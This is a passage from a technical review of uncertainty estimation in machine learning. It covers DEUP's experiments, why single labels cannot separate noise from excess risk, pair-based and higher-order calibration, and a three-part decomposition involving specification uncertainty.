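
The first tests concerned optimization, where the aim is to find the highest value of a function that takes substantial resources to evaluate. At each step, the algorithm picks the input with the greatest expected improvement over the best value so far. The expected improvement depends on a predicted value and its uncertainty, which DEUP estimated in these tests.

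The main benchmark was the Ackley function, which has many local peaks and a single highest one. In ten dimensions, starting from 20 points, an ordinary Gaussian process got stuck on local peaks, while DEUP reached the highest peak consistently over three runs. Lahlou and colleagues also added DEUP to TuRBO, a strong existing method that fits several local Gaussian processes. Given 120 evaluations, the combination beat TuRBO alone, especially in higher dimensions.

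In these tests the error predictor's only input was the variance of the Gaussian process. When it also received x, it overfitted and the search got worse. DEUP therefore corrected the scale of an existing uncertainty estimate, and it gave any two inputs with the same variance the same uncertainty estimate. This correction is useful, but it does not show that DEUP can locate a systematic error that the variance misses. On two simpler functions, of one and two dimensions, the main model was a neural network and the error predictor did receive x. DEUP was the only method that consistently found the highest peak of these functions within 56 evaluations.

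In CartPole, a standard reinforcement learning task, an agent balances a pole on a moving cart. The agent was a deep Q-network, which estimates the future reward of each action. The error predictor estimated the squared gap between the network's value for an action and a target made up of the reward received and the network's own estimate of later rewards. Its input was the log density of the states visited so far, and the agent added the predicted error to an action's value as a bonus for exploring. Over five runs, DEUP reached low regret (reward lost compared with the best play) sooner than random exploration, Monte Carlo dropout and the ensemble method Bootstrapped DQN. Lahlou and colleagues call this a proof of concept. Because the targets came partly from the network itself, the predicted error did not measure risk against fixed true labels.

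The drug experiment used 1,385 pairs of cancer drugs tested on one cell line, and the model predicted how sensitive the cells were to each pair. Lahlou and colleagues split the training data in half, so that the error output could learn from examples not used to train the main output. The correlation between predicted uncertainty and the size of the actual error was 0.47 for DEUP, 0.30 for an ensemble of three networks, 0.14 for Monte Carlo dropout and 0.12 for DUE, which puts an approximate Gaussian process on top of a neural network. DEUP's intervals were still far too narrow, containing 36 percent of the test results when they should have contained 68 percent. The ensemble's contained only 11 percent.

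For images, the main model classified the ten kinds of object in CIFAR-10 and was tested on photographs of house numbers from SVHN, which belong to none of those classes. To get training data on unfamiliar images for the error predictor, Lahlou and colleagues trained temporary classifiers on eight classes at a time and recorded their losses on the other two. They then measured the rank correlation between the predicted uncertainties and the actual losses on SVHN, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

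| Source of the uncertainty estimate | Rank correlation with loss on SVHN |
|---|---|
| DEUP with density, variance and membership bit | 0.426 |
| DEUP with density and variance | 0.419 |
| DEUP with image, density and variance | 0.382 |
| Deep ensemble of five networks | 0.381 |
| DUE variance, used directly | 0.378 |
| DEUP with image only | 0.352 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.287 |

With a larger network, the figures were 0.465 for DEUP and 0.401 for the ensemble. DEUP also had the highest correlations on CIFAR-10 images with 16 kinds of artificial corruption. It did no better than the ensemble at simply telling SVHN images from CIFAR-10 images.

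The full version of DEUP took its variance feature from DUE, so the rise in correlation from 0.378 to 0.426 came from combining that variance with two other features. An error predictor given only the image did worse than the variance alone, and adding the image to the density and variance made the result worse. The method's success here depended more on choosing good summary features than on a second network's ability to find the first one's mistakes in the raw input.

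None of these experiments subtracted a noise estimate. The optimization functions had no noise, and the CartPole agent used the predicted error directly. In the drug experiment, DEUP predicted total error, although Lahlou and colleagues note that repeated assays would have allowed a subtraction. They ignored noise in the image labels because measuring it would have required a study of human labelers. This made no difference on SVHN, where the correct answer for every image was "none of the ten classes". Because the labels had no randomness, all of the loss was excess, so the test could not show whether DEUP separates excess from noise.

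Lahlou and colleagues subtracted a noise estimate in only one example, a small regression problem in an appendix. They added Gaussian noise to a curve, drew two labels for each training input, fitted a straight line to the values of ½(y₁ − y₂)², and subtracted that line from the error predictor's output. They needed more held-out data than in the noiseless version because the errors were noisy. Some of the estimates were negative, although an excess risk cannot be, and they recommend clipping such values in practice.

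### Later uses

These results date from the early 2020s, and researchers in other fields have since used the idea. It suits simulations well because they have little or no noise to subtract. *Precision constraints on stellar physics from main sequence detached eclipsing binaries* (2026) describes a neural network that imitates MESA, a program that simulates stars. A random forest trained on the network's errors predicts where they are likely to be large. The astronomers stop running new simulations once the predicted error is well below the error of their observations, for instance a tenth of it. They do not use the name DEUP, but their error predictor serves the same purpose.

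Stock returns are at the other extreme and are very noisy. Sanderink (2026), in *When Alpha Breaks*, applied DEUP to a model that ranks up to 100 American stocks connected with AI by their expected return over the next 20 trading days. The loss was the difference between a stock's predicted and actual rank. The noise baseline used only information available on the day, since a trader couldn't use one computed with hindsight. The predicted losses had a rank correlation of only 0.16 to 0.19 with the actual ones, but stocks with higher estimates had larger errors on average.

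The estimates also had a median rank correlation of 0.616 with the strength of the model's signal. A stock predicted to come first or last can miss its predicted rank by more places than one predicted to finish in the middle, so the error predictor learned to predict larger errors at the extremes. The strategy makes its money at those extremes, so reducing every position in proportion to its estimated uncertainty hurt performance. Sanderink instead reduced only the most uncertain 15 percent of positions.

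*Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (Sanderink, 2026), a follow-up on the same stocks, tests whether the error predictor can warn that the whole model has stopped working. It cannot if the relation between inputs and labels changes while the distribution of inputs stays the same. A fixed error predictor depends only on the inputs, so its outputs keep the same distribution, although the model's excess risk may have risen sharply. Pooled over all stocks, the predicted errors had an AUROC of about 0.55 for identifying the days on which the ranking failed. (AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is chance.) On images, the same pooling scored 0.955 when corruption had changed the inputs and exactly 0.5 when Sanderink changed only the labels. A monitor that tracked the performance of recent rankings reached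 0.721 on the stocks. DEUP therefore needs fresh labels from time to time after deployment, even if the error predictor was accurate at the start.

### Why the total rests on the noise estimate

The error predictor can show where losses are high, but it adds nothing to what is known about their average. Suppose the fit in step 3 could be improved by adding a constant to every prediction. A least-squares fit would already have added it. At the best fit, the differences ℓᵢ − e(xᵢ) must therefore sum to zero, which gives

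(1/K) Σ e(xᵢ) = (1/K) Σ ℓᵢ

The right side is the held-out loss. The average of the excess-risk estimates is then

(1/K) Σ u(xᵢ) = held-out loss − (1/K) Σ a(xᵢ)

and the error predictor has dropped out. Early stopping or regularization may leave a small gap in the first equation. But the held-out loss is already an unbiased estimate of the total risk, so a gap is a flaw in e and carries no information about the excess.

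The model that always predicts 0.5 is the simplest example. The error predictor outputs 0.693 nats everywhere, whether the labels are coin flips or follow the unlearned 0.9/0.1 pattern. The difference in excess risk therefore comes entirely from a(x), which must be 0.693 in the first case and 0.325 in the second. The error predictor's average output cannot reveal a pattern that the main model missed, though the error predictor might still reveal one in some other way.

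Two common adjustments make the estimated total less accurate. The first is fitting the logarithm of the loss, as Lahlou and colleagues did in several experiments because the errors varied over orders of magnitude. This gives a geometric mean, which is lower than the ordinary mean whenever losses vary. For a Bayes predictor that gives a label its true probability of 0.9, the mean loss is 0.325 nats and the geometric mean is 0.143, so subtracting the correct noise would give an excess of −0.18. The second is replacing negative estimates with zero, as Sanderink does. If the true excess is zero everywhere and the estimates are 0.05 too high at half of the inputs and 0.05 too low at the rest, their average is correctly zero, but clipping raises it to 0.025. Neither adjustment does much harm if the estimates are used only to rank inputs.

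Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, benchmarked DEUP without an independent source for a(x). They took the inputs of 13 real datasets and generated artificial labels from known functions with known noise, so they could compute the right answers. They had no repeated labels to give DEUP, so they set a(x) everywhere to the main model's mean squared error on held-out data. Because e(x) averages to the same quantity, the average estimated excess is about zero for any predictor, good or bad. They added a constant to all the estimates to avoid negative values, which preserved their order but made their level arbitrary.

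They scored only the ranking of inputs, and DEUP did poorly on that too. Across 17 methods, the rank correlation with the true epistemic uncertainty ranged from 0.16 to 0.69, and DEUP's was one of the two lowest. Subtracting a constant leaves the inputs ranked by total risk, which can differ from their ranking by epistemic uncertainty when the noise varies between inputs, as it did in three of the four noise settings. When models trained on white wines had to recognize red ones as unfamiliar, DEUP's AUROC was 0.590, against 0.968 for a deep ensemble.

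The comparison is somewhat unfair to DEUP. Wizgall and colleagues used the version for fixed datasets, without the density and variance features that had mattered most in the original image experiment. Their measure of epistemic uncertainty also averages over all functions that remain plausible given the data, whereas DEUP tries to estimate the excess risk under the true function. All 17 methods tracked that excess risk poorly. The result is good evidence that DEUP with a constant noise estimate performs badly when noise varies, but weaker evidence about DEUP with a good noise estimate.

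The smaller the excess, the more accurate the noise estimate has to be. If all inputs are like the earlier example, in which the predictor gives 0.81 to labels with a true probability of 0.9, the held-out loss is 0.356 nats, of which 0.325 is noise and 0.03 is excess. An error of 0.05 nats in the noise estimate would then change the estimated excess to 0.08 or −0.02 nats, depending on the direction of the error.

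| Noise estimate (nats) | Estimated excess (nats) | True excess (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.275 (too low by 0.05) | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| 0.325 (correct) | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 0.375 (too high by 0.05) | −0.02 | 0.03 |
| 0 (noise ignored) | 0.36 | 0.03 |

In the first row the estimate is more than twice the true value, and in the third it is negative. Clipping the negative estimate to zero would make the predictor look perfect. The noise estimates in these rows, 0.275 and 0.375, correspond to true label probabilities of about 0.92 and 0.88, so an error of about two percentage points is enough to bring the estimated excess down to zero or below.

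Neither a better error predictor nor more held-out data would make the estimate of excess risk more accurate. With a million test examples, the standard error of the average loss is 0.0004 nats, but the estimated excess risk is still off by 0.05 nats.

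## The view that several labels per input are needed

An error predictor needs a separate estimate of the noise, and a dataset with one label per input may not contain enough information to estimate it. Some researchers therefore collect two or more independent labels for the same input. They argue that one label per input is not enough to separate noise from excess risk without assumptions about the data.

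### Why single labels are not enough

Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, illustrate the problem with a model that reads X-ray scans and gives many of them a 50 percent chance of needing a cast. Every one of those scans might be ambiguous, so that doctors would disagree about it, or half might clearly need a cast and half clearly not, with the model unable to tell which are which. If each scan appears only once, with one doctor's opinion, both cases produce an even mix of yes and no. Intermediate cases, such as the earlier 0.9/0.1 example, do too. The excess log loss of a prediction of 0.5 could therefore be anything from 0 to 0.693 nats.

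A better model might find a feature that separates the scans. Failing to find one is only weak evidence that none exists, because the pattern may be too fine to learn from the available data. Some methods would find the true label probabilities given unlimited data, but no finite amount is enough for every possible pattern.

Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, proves a precise version of this for labels of 0 and 1. An algorithm receives n labeled examples and a new input, and returns an interval for the probability that the new label is 1. Barber requires the interval to contain the true probability at least 90 percent of the time (or at any other chosen rate), whatever the distribution of inputs and labels. This is a fairly weak requirement, because the 90 percent is an average over training sets and new inputs, so the intervals may fail more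 often in some regions than in others. If no single input value has positive probability, so that inputs never repeat, two things follow:

- The interval must also contain the new label itself, which is 0 or 1, at least 90 percent of the time.
- The expected length of the interval has a lower bound that depends on the true label probabilities but not on n.

If every label is a fair coin flip, the formula gives a lower bound of 0.9, so the intervals cover nearly the whole range from 0 to 1. In the 0.9/0.1 example, the bound is 0.5. More data would not lower either bound, even though both patterns are very simple.

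The reason is the same as with the X-rays. Suppose that in one case every label is a fair coin flip, and in another each possible input gets one coin flip, whose result is its permanent label. If no input repeats, nobody can tell the two cases apart from the data, so the algorithm returns the same intervals in both. But in the second case the true probability at each input is 0 or 1, and the intervals have to contain it 90 percent of the time.

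Barber's result rules out an error bar that is valid for every distribution and also narrow when the pattern happens to be simple. Accurate estimates are still possible, and a simple method applied to fair coins may well output something close to 0.5 everywhere. By the same reasoning, an upper limit on the average excess risk of the model that always predicts 0.5 can almost never be below 0.693 nats if it is valid for every distribution. The held-out loss already gave that limit.

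Lee and Barber (2021), in *Distribution-free inference for regression*, show that if n inputs are drawn from M equally likely values, the intervals can become narrow once M is well below n², because the sample then contains many repeated inputs. The expected number of matching pairs is about n²/(2M). With a million possible inputs, 10,000 examples would cover only about one percent of them but would include about 50 matching pairs. Photographs and paragraphs of text almost never repeat by chance, so for these someone has to collect the repeats on purpose.

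### Assumptions that make single labels enough

Developers who have only one label per input can still separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty if they know something about the noise or about the pattern. DEUP can assume that there is no noise when the labels come from a simulator, but this assumption is much less safe for human judgments. If people disagree about some images, the method counts their disagreement as epistemic uncertainty.

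Another option is to assume that similar inputs have similar label probabilities, so that an input's neighbors serve as approximate repeats when the data are dense enough. The amount of data needed grows quickly with the number of input dimensions, d. If the label probability changes at a limited rate, Barber gives the error of a nearest-neighbor estimate from n data points as roughly n^(−1/(2+d)). Halving the error then takes 8 times as much data in one dimension and about 4,000 times as much in ten. The relevant d may be smaller than the number of measurements per input if the data lie near a lower-dimensional surface, as images may.

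One also has to know how smoothly the label probabilities vary across inputs. Lee and Barber point out that narrow intervals are possible if this smoothness is known, but that no method can in general learn it from the data and adjust the intervals to match. If the probabilities vary over distances shorter than the gaps between examples, real differences between neighboring examples look like noise, and the estimated excess risk is too low.

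A parametric model instead assumes a specific form, such as noise with the same variance everywhere or label probabilities that follow a logistic curve. With d parameters, the error then falls much faster, at about √(d/n). But if the form is wrong, the model counts the misfit as noise, as does the earlier model that can output only one constant. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) gives a less extreme example, in which the probability curve has both slow and rapid variation. With plenty of data but only one label per input, an ensemble and a Gaussian process with an unsuitable prior both gave low uncertainty estimates even though they failed to fit part of the curve.

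### What a second label adds

A second doctor's label for each scan makes the two X-ray cases easy to tell apart. The two doctors disagree half the time if the scans are ambiguous and never if the answers are clear. The table compares three groups of inputs that all receive a prediction of 0.5.

| True label probabilities | Chance that both labels are 1 | Excess squared loss | Excess log loss (nats) |
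|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for every input | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 for half, 0.1 for half | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.368 |
| 1 for half, 0 for half | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.693 |

In every row, the chance that both labels are 1 is 0.25 plus the excess squared loss. If an input has label 1 with probability p, two independent labels are both 1 with probability p². In the second row, the average of p² is (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41, and the square of the average p is 0.25. The difference, 0.16, is the variance of p across the group. It is also the average squared difference between p and the prediction of 0.5, which is the excess squared loss.

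The same idea works for predictions that are wrong on average. Let f be the prediction at an input and y₁ and y₂ its two labels. Since the labels are independent given the input, the average product of the two errors is the product of their averages:

E[(y₁ − f)(y₂ − f)] = (p − f)²

The right side is the excess squared loss, so averaging the product over held-out pairs gives an unbiased estimate of any predictor's total excess squared loss, without a model of the noise. This matches DEUP's correction for repeated measurements, because subtracting ½(y₁ − y₂)² from the average squared loss on the two labels leaves the same product. Lee and Barber base their intervals on the same quantity, which they compute from inputs that happen to repeat.

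One pair gives very little information about its own input. When the prediction is 0.5, for example, the product is always 0.25 or −0.25. But the average becomes precise quickly, and in the 0.9/0.1 example a hundred pairs would give 0.16 with a standard error of about 0.02. Small excesses take more data. If a predictor gives 0.81 to labels with a true probability of 0.9, the excess squared loss is 0.0081, and reducing the standard error to a third of that takes about 1,300 pairs. More pairs always improve the estimate, whereas more single labels do not correct a wrong noise estimate.

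### Training a model to predict pairs

Johnson and colleagues also use pairs of labels during training, so that the model itself estimates its error at each input. The model assigns a probability to every possible pair, and they train it with ordinary log loss on inputs that have two labels each. Its output is equivalent to predicting the first label, then predicting the second given the first.

They compare this to a student who can look at someone else's answer before writing one. Looking helps only a student who does not already know the answer. Similarly, if all inputs are fair coins, a first label of 1 is no reason to change the prediction of 0.5 for the second. If the model cannot distinguish the 0.9 inputs from the 0.1 inputs, a first label of 1 suggests that this is a 0.9 input, and the best prediction for the second label rises to 0.82. Johnson and colleagues call this use of the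 first label "cheating", and they measure it by

V(y) = q(y) × [q(y | y) − q(y)]

where q(y) is the predicted probability of label y, and q(y | y) is its predicted probability as the second label when the first was also y. In the example this gives 0.5 × (0.82 − 0.5) = 0.16, the excess squared loss.

They call a model second-order calibrated if, for each group of inputs it treats alike, it correctly reports the averages, variances and covariances of the true label probabilities. Their main theorem states that a pair predictor is calibrated in the ordinary sense, with each pair counted as a single outcome, exactly when its single-label predictions and the covariances derived from its pair predictions are second-order calibrated. The idea of the proof is that a calibrated pair predictor gives labels a and b the group's average of p(a)p(b), and subtracting the product of the averages of p(a)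 and p(b) leaves their covariance. The theorem is useful because anyone with enough pairs can check ordinary calibration on them, even though nobody observes the true probabilities.

For a calibrated pair predictor, the average of V(y) equals the average squared gap between the predicted and true probabilities of y, which limits how often large gaps can occur. For example, among inputs with a prediction of 0.5 and a V(y) of at most 0.0005, at least 95 percent have a true probability between 0.4 and 0.6.

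Johnson and colleagues derive a second measure for models that generate text, to help them avoid answers that could never be correct. The confidence in an answer is q(y)/q(y | y), its probability before cheating divided by its probability after. If a calibrated model answers only when this ratio is at least 0.95, at most 5 percent of its answers have a true probability of zero. The bound can be loose. In the 0.9/0.1 example the ratio is 0.61, so the bound allows up to 39 percent of answers to be impossible, although neither label is impossible for any input.

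Real models are not perfectly calibrated, so Johnson and colleagues add a correction for labels of 0 and 1. They compute the product of the two errors on held-out pairs, divide it by the model's own variance estimate (with a small minimum to avoid dividing by zero), and find an upper confidence limit for the average ratio. They then multiply the variance estimates by this limit. The resulting intervals are valid on average over inputs, for any model and any distribution. This is consistent with Barber, whose proof depends on having only one label per input.

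### Tests of pair prediction

The most informative test used CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs, each labeled by more than 50 people. The task was to predict what share of people would choose each of ten labels. Johnson and colleagues trained two pair predictors, one based on an ordinary network and one on SNGP, a network that includes an approximate Gaussian process. The other methods were trained on the same labels as separate examples. In a harder version of the task, the researchers added extra classes and scrambled the center of each image so that the networks would fit less well. The table compares each method's estimate of its own average squared error with the actual value, both summed over labels.

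| Method | Predicted error | Actual error | Predicted error, harder task | Actual error, harder task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair predictor, SNGP | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |
| Pair predictor, ordinary network | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| SNGP's own variance | 0.005 | 0.052 | 0.033 | 0.145 |
| Single network, assuming no noise | 0.142 | 0.065 | 0.682 | 0.161 |

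The pair predictors estimated their actual error closely on both tasks, with about the same accuracy as comparable models trained on single labels. The ensemble's actual error nearly tripled on the harder task, but the disagreement among its members did not change. The method in the last row, which wrongly assumes that labels have no noise, overestimated its error by a factor of two on the first task and four on the second.

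Models trained on pairs sometimes overfitted the small dataset and gave negative variances, which are impossible. Johnson and colleagues added a small penalty to discourage these estimates.

In a second test, a small language model learned to answer requests about the digits of π. Each training answer was a random true statement about the digit, such as its name, its spelling or whether it was even. The model could therefore give an answer a low probability either because it had not learned the digit or because there were many ways to phrase the answer. Requests for early digits were more common in training, so the model learned those and had to guess later ones. For one digit that it had not learned, the statement that the digit was spelled "seven" had a confidence of 0.094 and the statement that the digit was even had 0.53. These are close to the 0.1 and 0.5 chances that blind guesses would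 be correct. Other statements fit less well, and two statements that the digit was six had confidences of 0.25 and 0.29.

The share of false statements was usually at or below the theoretical bound. Filtering by the confidence measure also let through more answers at a given error rate than filtering by probability or by grouping answers with the same meaning. But the ratio sometimes exceeded 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model, and for a few garbled answers it reached 10,000 or more. Johnson and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of calibrating predictions over all possible pairs of texts. They recommend rejecting answers whose ratio is far from 1 in either direction.

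The third test was a grid world in which an agent could take a shortcut across a frozen lake, part of which was unsafe. A model learned from pairs of expert routes. The experts always knew where the unsafe patch was, but the model could see it only half the time. Ordinary imitation would have led the model to cross at random when the patch was hidden. With the confidence filter, it crossed when it could see the patch and otherwise took the longer way around. This depended on both experts in a pair having the same unsafe patch, so that one route carried information about the other.

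### Higher-order calibration

Ahdritz and colleagues extend the idea from two labels per input to any number. They consider predictors, such as ensembles, that output a mixture of label distributions (a second-order distribution) for each input. Such a predictor is higher-order calibrated if, across all the inputs that receive the same mixture, that mixture matches the actual mixture of their true label distributions. For the clear X-rays, it would have to predict a half-and-half mixture of "certainly yes" and "certainly no" instead of a single probability of 0.5.

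Ahdritz and colleagues' main theorem is that if a predictor is higher-order calibrated, both parts of the usual ensemble split are correct on average within each group. The average entropy of the mixture's components equals the average noise. The mutual information equals the average KL divergence from the true label probabilities to their mean, which is the average excess log loss of the averaged prediction. The Bayesian derivation reached the same equality by averaging over a posterior and assuming that the model was correct. Here the average is over actual inputs, and the result holds however the predictor was built and whatever the true distribution is. They also prove a converse, that only a higher-order calibrated predictor gets the average noise right for every concave measure of entropy.

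Checking this fully would require the true label distributions, but one can observe only a set of k labels per input, which Ahdritz and colleagues call a k-snapshot. They define a weaker property, kth-order calibration, which requires the predicted distribution of snapshots to match the real one. With k = 1 this is ordinary calibration, and with k = 2 it is the property that Johnson and colleagues studied. As k grows, kth-order calibration approaches full higher-order calibration, with a remaining gap of at most ℓ/(2√k), where ℓ is the number of possible labels. The gap is a distance between mixtures and is never more than 2. For yes-or-no labels, a hundred labels per input reduce the bound to 0.1. For ten classes and 50 labels per input, the bound is still 0.71, so it guarantees little for a dataset like CIFAR-10H.

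### Why log loss needs more than two labels

Two labels per input are enough for squared loss because the noise at an input is p(1 − p), or p − p², where p is the probability that the label is 1. Single labels give the average of p, and pairs of labels for the same input give the average of p². The entropy of a label is not a polynomial in p, so its average depends on more about the mixture than these two averages.

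For example, two labels per input cannot distinguish the group with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 from one in which 32 percent of inputs always have label 1, 32 percent always have label 0 and 36 percent have either label with equal probability. In each group, both labels are 1 with probability 0.41. But the average noise is 0.325 nats in the first group and 0.250 in the second, and the excess log loss of predicting 0.5 is 0.368 nats in the first and 0.444 in the second. A third label would not help, because both groups are symmetric. With four labels, all of them are 1 with probability 0.328 in the first group and 0.343 in the second, a difference that takes a lot of data to detect.

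Pairs of labels still narrow the range of possible excess log loss considerably. If the average probability of label 1 is 0.5 and both labels are 1 with probability 0.41, the smallest possible excess log loss is 0.368 nats and the largest is 0.444. With single labels, the range is 0 to 0.693.

In theory, estimating the entropy precisely takes many labels. Ahdritz and colleagues show that for yes-or-no labels, k labels per input can estimate the average entropy to within ε if k grows roughly as (1/ε)^1.39, but the number of snapshots in their bound then grows exponentially in (1/ε)^1.39. For squared loss, two labels per input are enough, and the number of pairs grows only as 1/ε².

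### Results with more labels

Ahdritz and colleagues tested a procedure that does not retrain the model. They grouped images by the model's top label and its confidence. For each group, they collected the snapshots (histograms of labels) from a calibration set and used them as the predicted mixture. The table gives the average error in the estimated noise on CIFAR-10H and on FER+, a set of about 36,000 photographs of faces, each labeled for expression by ten people.

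| Labels per image | Error on CIFAR-10H | Error on FER+ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.501 | 0.615 |
| 2 | 0.307 | 0.349 |
| 5 | 0.158 | not tested |
| 10 | 0.088 | 0.041 |
| 50 | 0.026 | not tested |

Part of the large improvement with more labels comes from how the procedure estimates entropy. It computes the entropy of each small histogram, and this estimate is too low on average. Two flips of a fair coin match half the time, and a matching pair has an entropy of zero, so the estimate averages 0.347 nats when the true entropy is 0.693. In the 0.9/0.1 example, the procedure would estimate 0.125 nats of noise from pairs, although the same pairs are enough to show that the noise is at least 0.250 nats. A better estimator might therefore be more accurate with two labels than the table suggests.

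The reference values have the same flaw because they are also entropies of histograms, and on FER+ each histogram has only ten labels. The small errors at the bottom of the table therefore mean that the estimates match the entropy of labels from a panel of ten, which may differ somewhat from the true noise.

On CIFAR-10H, Ahdritz and colleagues' ensemble of eight networks used no repeated labels and had an error of 0.308, no worse than the two-label procedure. Johnson and colleagues found their ensemble far too confident, but the two groups measured different things. Johnson and colleagues compared predicted with actual squared error, for which pairs of labels are sufficient, while Ahdritz and colleagues compared entropies using an estimator that is poor when k is small. The case for pairs is therefore stronger for squared loss than for log loss.

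### Repairing an existing uncertainty estimate

Labeling a whole training set twice would be expensive, and more recent work suggests that it is often unnecessary. Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues (2026), in *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration*, take a model that already reports a mean and a variance, such as an ensemble trained on single labels, and use a separate set of label pairs to correct both. For inputs with similar reported values, the pairs show the actual averages of p and p². The corrected variance is the average of p² minus the square of the average of p. They call the method second-order Platt scaling, after a standard way of recalibrating probabilities.

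Even with pairs, some smoothing is necessary. If the model reports a slightly different mean and variance for every input, there are no groups to average over, and the worst-case error may not shrink no matter how many pairs one collects. Ciosek and colleagues solve this by adding a little random noise to the reported values, both when fitting the correction and when using the model. The error in measuring the altered model's calibration falls almost as fast as 1/√n for n pairs, and they prove that no method can do substantially better.

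In a simulation, they trained 20 networks on the same 24 examples, so that the disagreement among them was nearly useless as a guide to error. Its correlation with the true variance was 0.10, which rose to 0.74 after a correction based on 20,000 pairs. They also report gains on real votes from crowd workers, but they constructed the model's scores so that any method using the mean alone or the variance alone would fail. That experiment demonstrates the correction step but is weak evidence of how much ordinary models would benefit.

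Hoarau (2026), in *Can we trust our models?*, proposes a test for second-order predictors that needs only one label per input. Among inputs that receive the same second-order distribution, the frequency of label 1 should equal that distribution's mean. This is stricter than ordinary calibration because inputs whose distributions have the same mean but different spreads are tested separately. A model that is reliable when its ensemble members agree but biased when they disagree would fail the test.

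But a predictor can pass the test even if its spread is the wrong size. For example, if half of the labels are 1, a model that gives every input a mean of 0.5 passes with any spread, whether the labels are coin flips or fixed answers. Hoarau proves that when a predictor passes, knowing its spread doesn't help predict the label once the mean is known. Testing with one label per input can therefore detect some wrong uncertainty estimates but can't confirm that an estimate is correct.

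### The limits of repeated labels

The guarantees are averages over inputs that the model treats alike. In the group with 64 percent fixed answers and 36 percent fair coins, the average excess squared loss of predicting 0.5 is 0.16, but the excess loss is 0.25 for each fixed answer and zero for each coin. Ahdritz and colleagues consider this unavoidable, since the model does not distinguish the inputs in a group. One could find the noise at a particular input by labeling it many times, but few inputs justify the cost.

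Larger snapshots also need more data. The number of snapshots required in each group grows at most as ℓᵏ, the number of possible labels raised to the power k. Ignoring the order of labels within a snapshot reduces the number of combinations from 100,000 to 2,002 for ten labels and k = 5, and to only k + 1 for yes-or-no labels. Even with this smaller count, guaranteeing an accuracy of 0.1 in the ten-label case would take more than 250,000 snapshots per group. The CIFAR-10H experiment averaged about 50 images per group, so its good results are evidence that the method can work with far less data than the theory requires, though the theory does not guarantee them. For free text the number of possible labels is practically unlimited, which fits the erratic confidence values in the π experiment.

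A second label for an old input also costs about as much as a first label for a new one, and labeling the new input might improve the predictor more. Ahdritz and colleagues leave this trade-off open. It matters less for measuring total excess squared loss, because only a held-out sample needs second labels.

The labels must also be independent given the input. If the second doctor has read the first one's report, the two will agree too often and the estimated excess risk will be too high.

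Some outcomes cannot be repeated. A patient either returns to the hospital or does not, and a stock has only one return over a given month. Repeated labels are easier to get for a photograph, which can be shown to another annotator, or when a small model learns to imitate a large one, which can supply as many answers as needed. Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not apply to outcomes that cannot be repeated. For these, developers have to rely on assumptions about smoothness or the form of the noise, which single labels cannot fully verify.

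## The view that there is no single split to find

Some researchers doubt that there is one correct way to divide a predictor's loss into noise and excess risk. Estimates based on disagreement, error prediction and repeated labels all depend on such a division. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment* (2025) lists other meanings of epistemic uncertainty besides disagreement and excess risk, including the number of models that fit the data and how far an input lies from the training examples. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, argue that popular definitions of the two uncertainties directly contradict each other.

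### Noise depends on what counts as the input

In the 0.9/0.1 example, the model that always predicts 0.5 loses 0.693 nats, of which 0.368 is excess risk, because each input contains enough information to identify its half. If the developer deletes the field that identifies the half, the model still makes the same predictions and has the same loss, but 0.5 is now the best possible prediction, so the 0.368 nats are noise.

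*JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds of uncertainty, notes that measuring more features and adding them to x can reduce noise. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) gives the example of a die roll, which is predictable given enough microscopic information and random only for a model that does not track it. On this view, "irreducible" noise depends on what someone chose to measure.

Vashurin and colleagues build this dependence into the decomposition. Let z be a hidden fact that would complete the input, such as which race a user means by "Who won the race?". Let p_z be the true label probabilities once z is known, and p their average over the values of z that are consistent with x. Under log loss, the risk of a prediction q has three parts:

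R(f, x) = E[H(p_z)] + E[KL(p_z‖p)] + KL(p‖q)

The first term is residual aleatoric uncertainty, which remains even when z is known. The second is specification uncertainty, the expected gain from learning z. The third is the excess risk. The first two add up to H(p), the noise in the two-part split.

| Model that always predicts 0.5 | Residual noise | Specification | Excess risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
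| Input identifies the half | 0.325 | 0 | 0.368 | 0.693 |
| Input does not identify the half | 0.325 | 0.368 | 0 | 0.693 |

Names for these terms vary. In two earlier methods for language models, Hou and colleagues (2024) and Walha and colleagues (2026) call the gain from clarification aleatoric and the remainder epistemic. Vashurin and colleagues object that the remainder can be positive even for a perfect predictor, if the outcome is still random once the question is clear. The label "epistemic" would then lead a developer to try to improve a model that cannot be improved.

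Ordinary data cannot separate residual noise from specification uncertainty, because pairs of x and y determine p but not how it arises from the different p_z. Vashurin and colleagues therefore had a large language model write five possible clarifications of each question. In one test, they removed key information from half of the passages accompanying the questions, then used ensembles of a small language model to detect which questions were affected. The specification term had an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.54 for the residual term and 0.52 for the epistemic term. The usual noise estimate, computed without clarifications, reached 0.74. The gain was larger on naturally ambiguous questions, where the specification term scored 0.66 and the usual noise estimate was at chance. These results depend on how well the generated clarifications match what users might mean.

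The three-part split also shows how repeated labels can mislead. Suppose the input is a patient's written record, and two doctors label each case after examining the patient. Both see a symptom that the record omits. Half of the patients have it, and the probability of label 1 is 0.9 with the symptom and 0.1 without it. A predictor given only the record can do no better than to predict 0.5, and its excess squared loss is then zero. But both labels are 1 with probability 0.41, so the average product of its errors on the two labels is 0.16. The doctors' labels are independent given the patient but not given the record, so differences between them reflect only the residual noise, and the method counts the specification term as excess. To measure the excess relative to the record, the developer would need labels from two different patients with identical records. Johnson and colleagues deliberately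 used this effect in the frozen-lake experiment.

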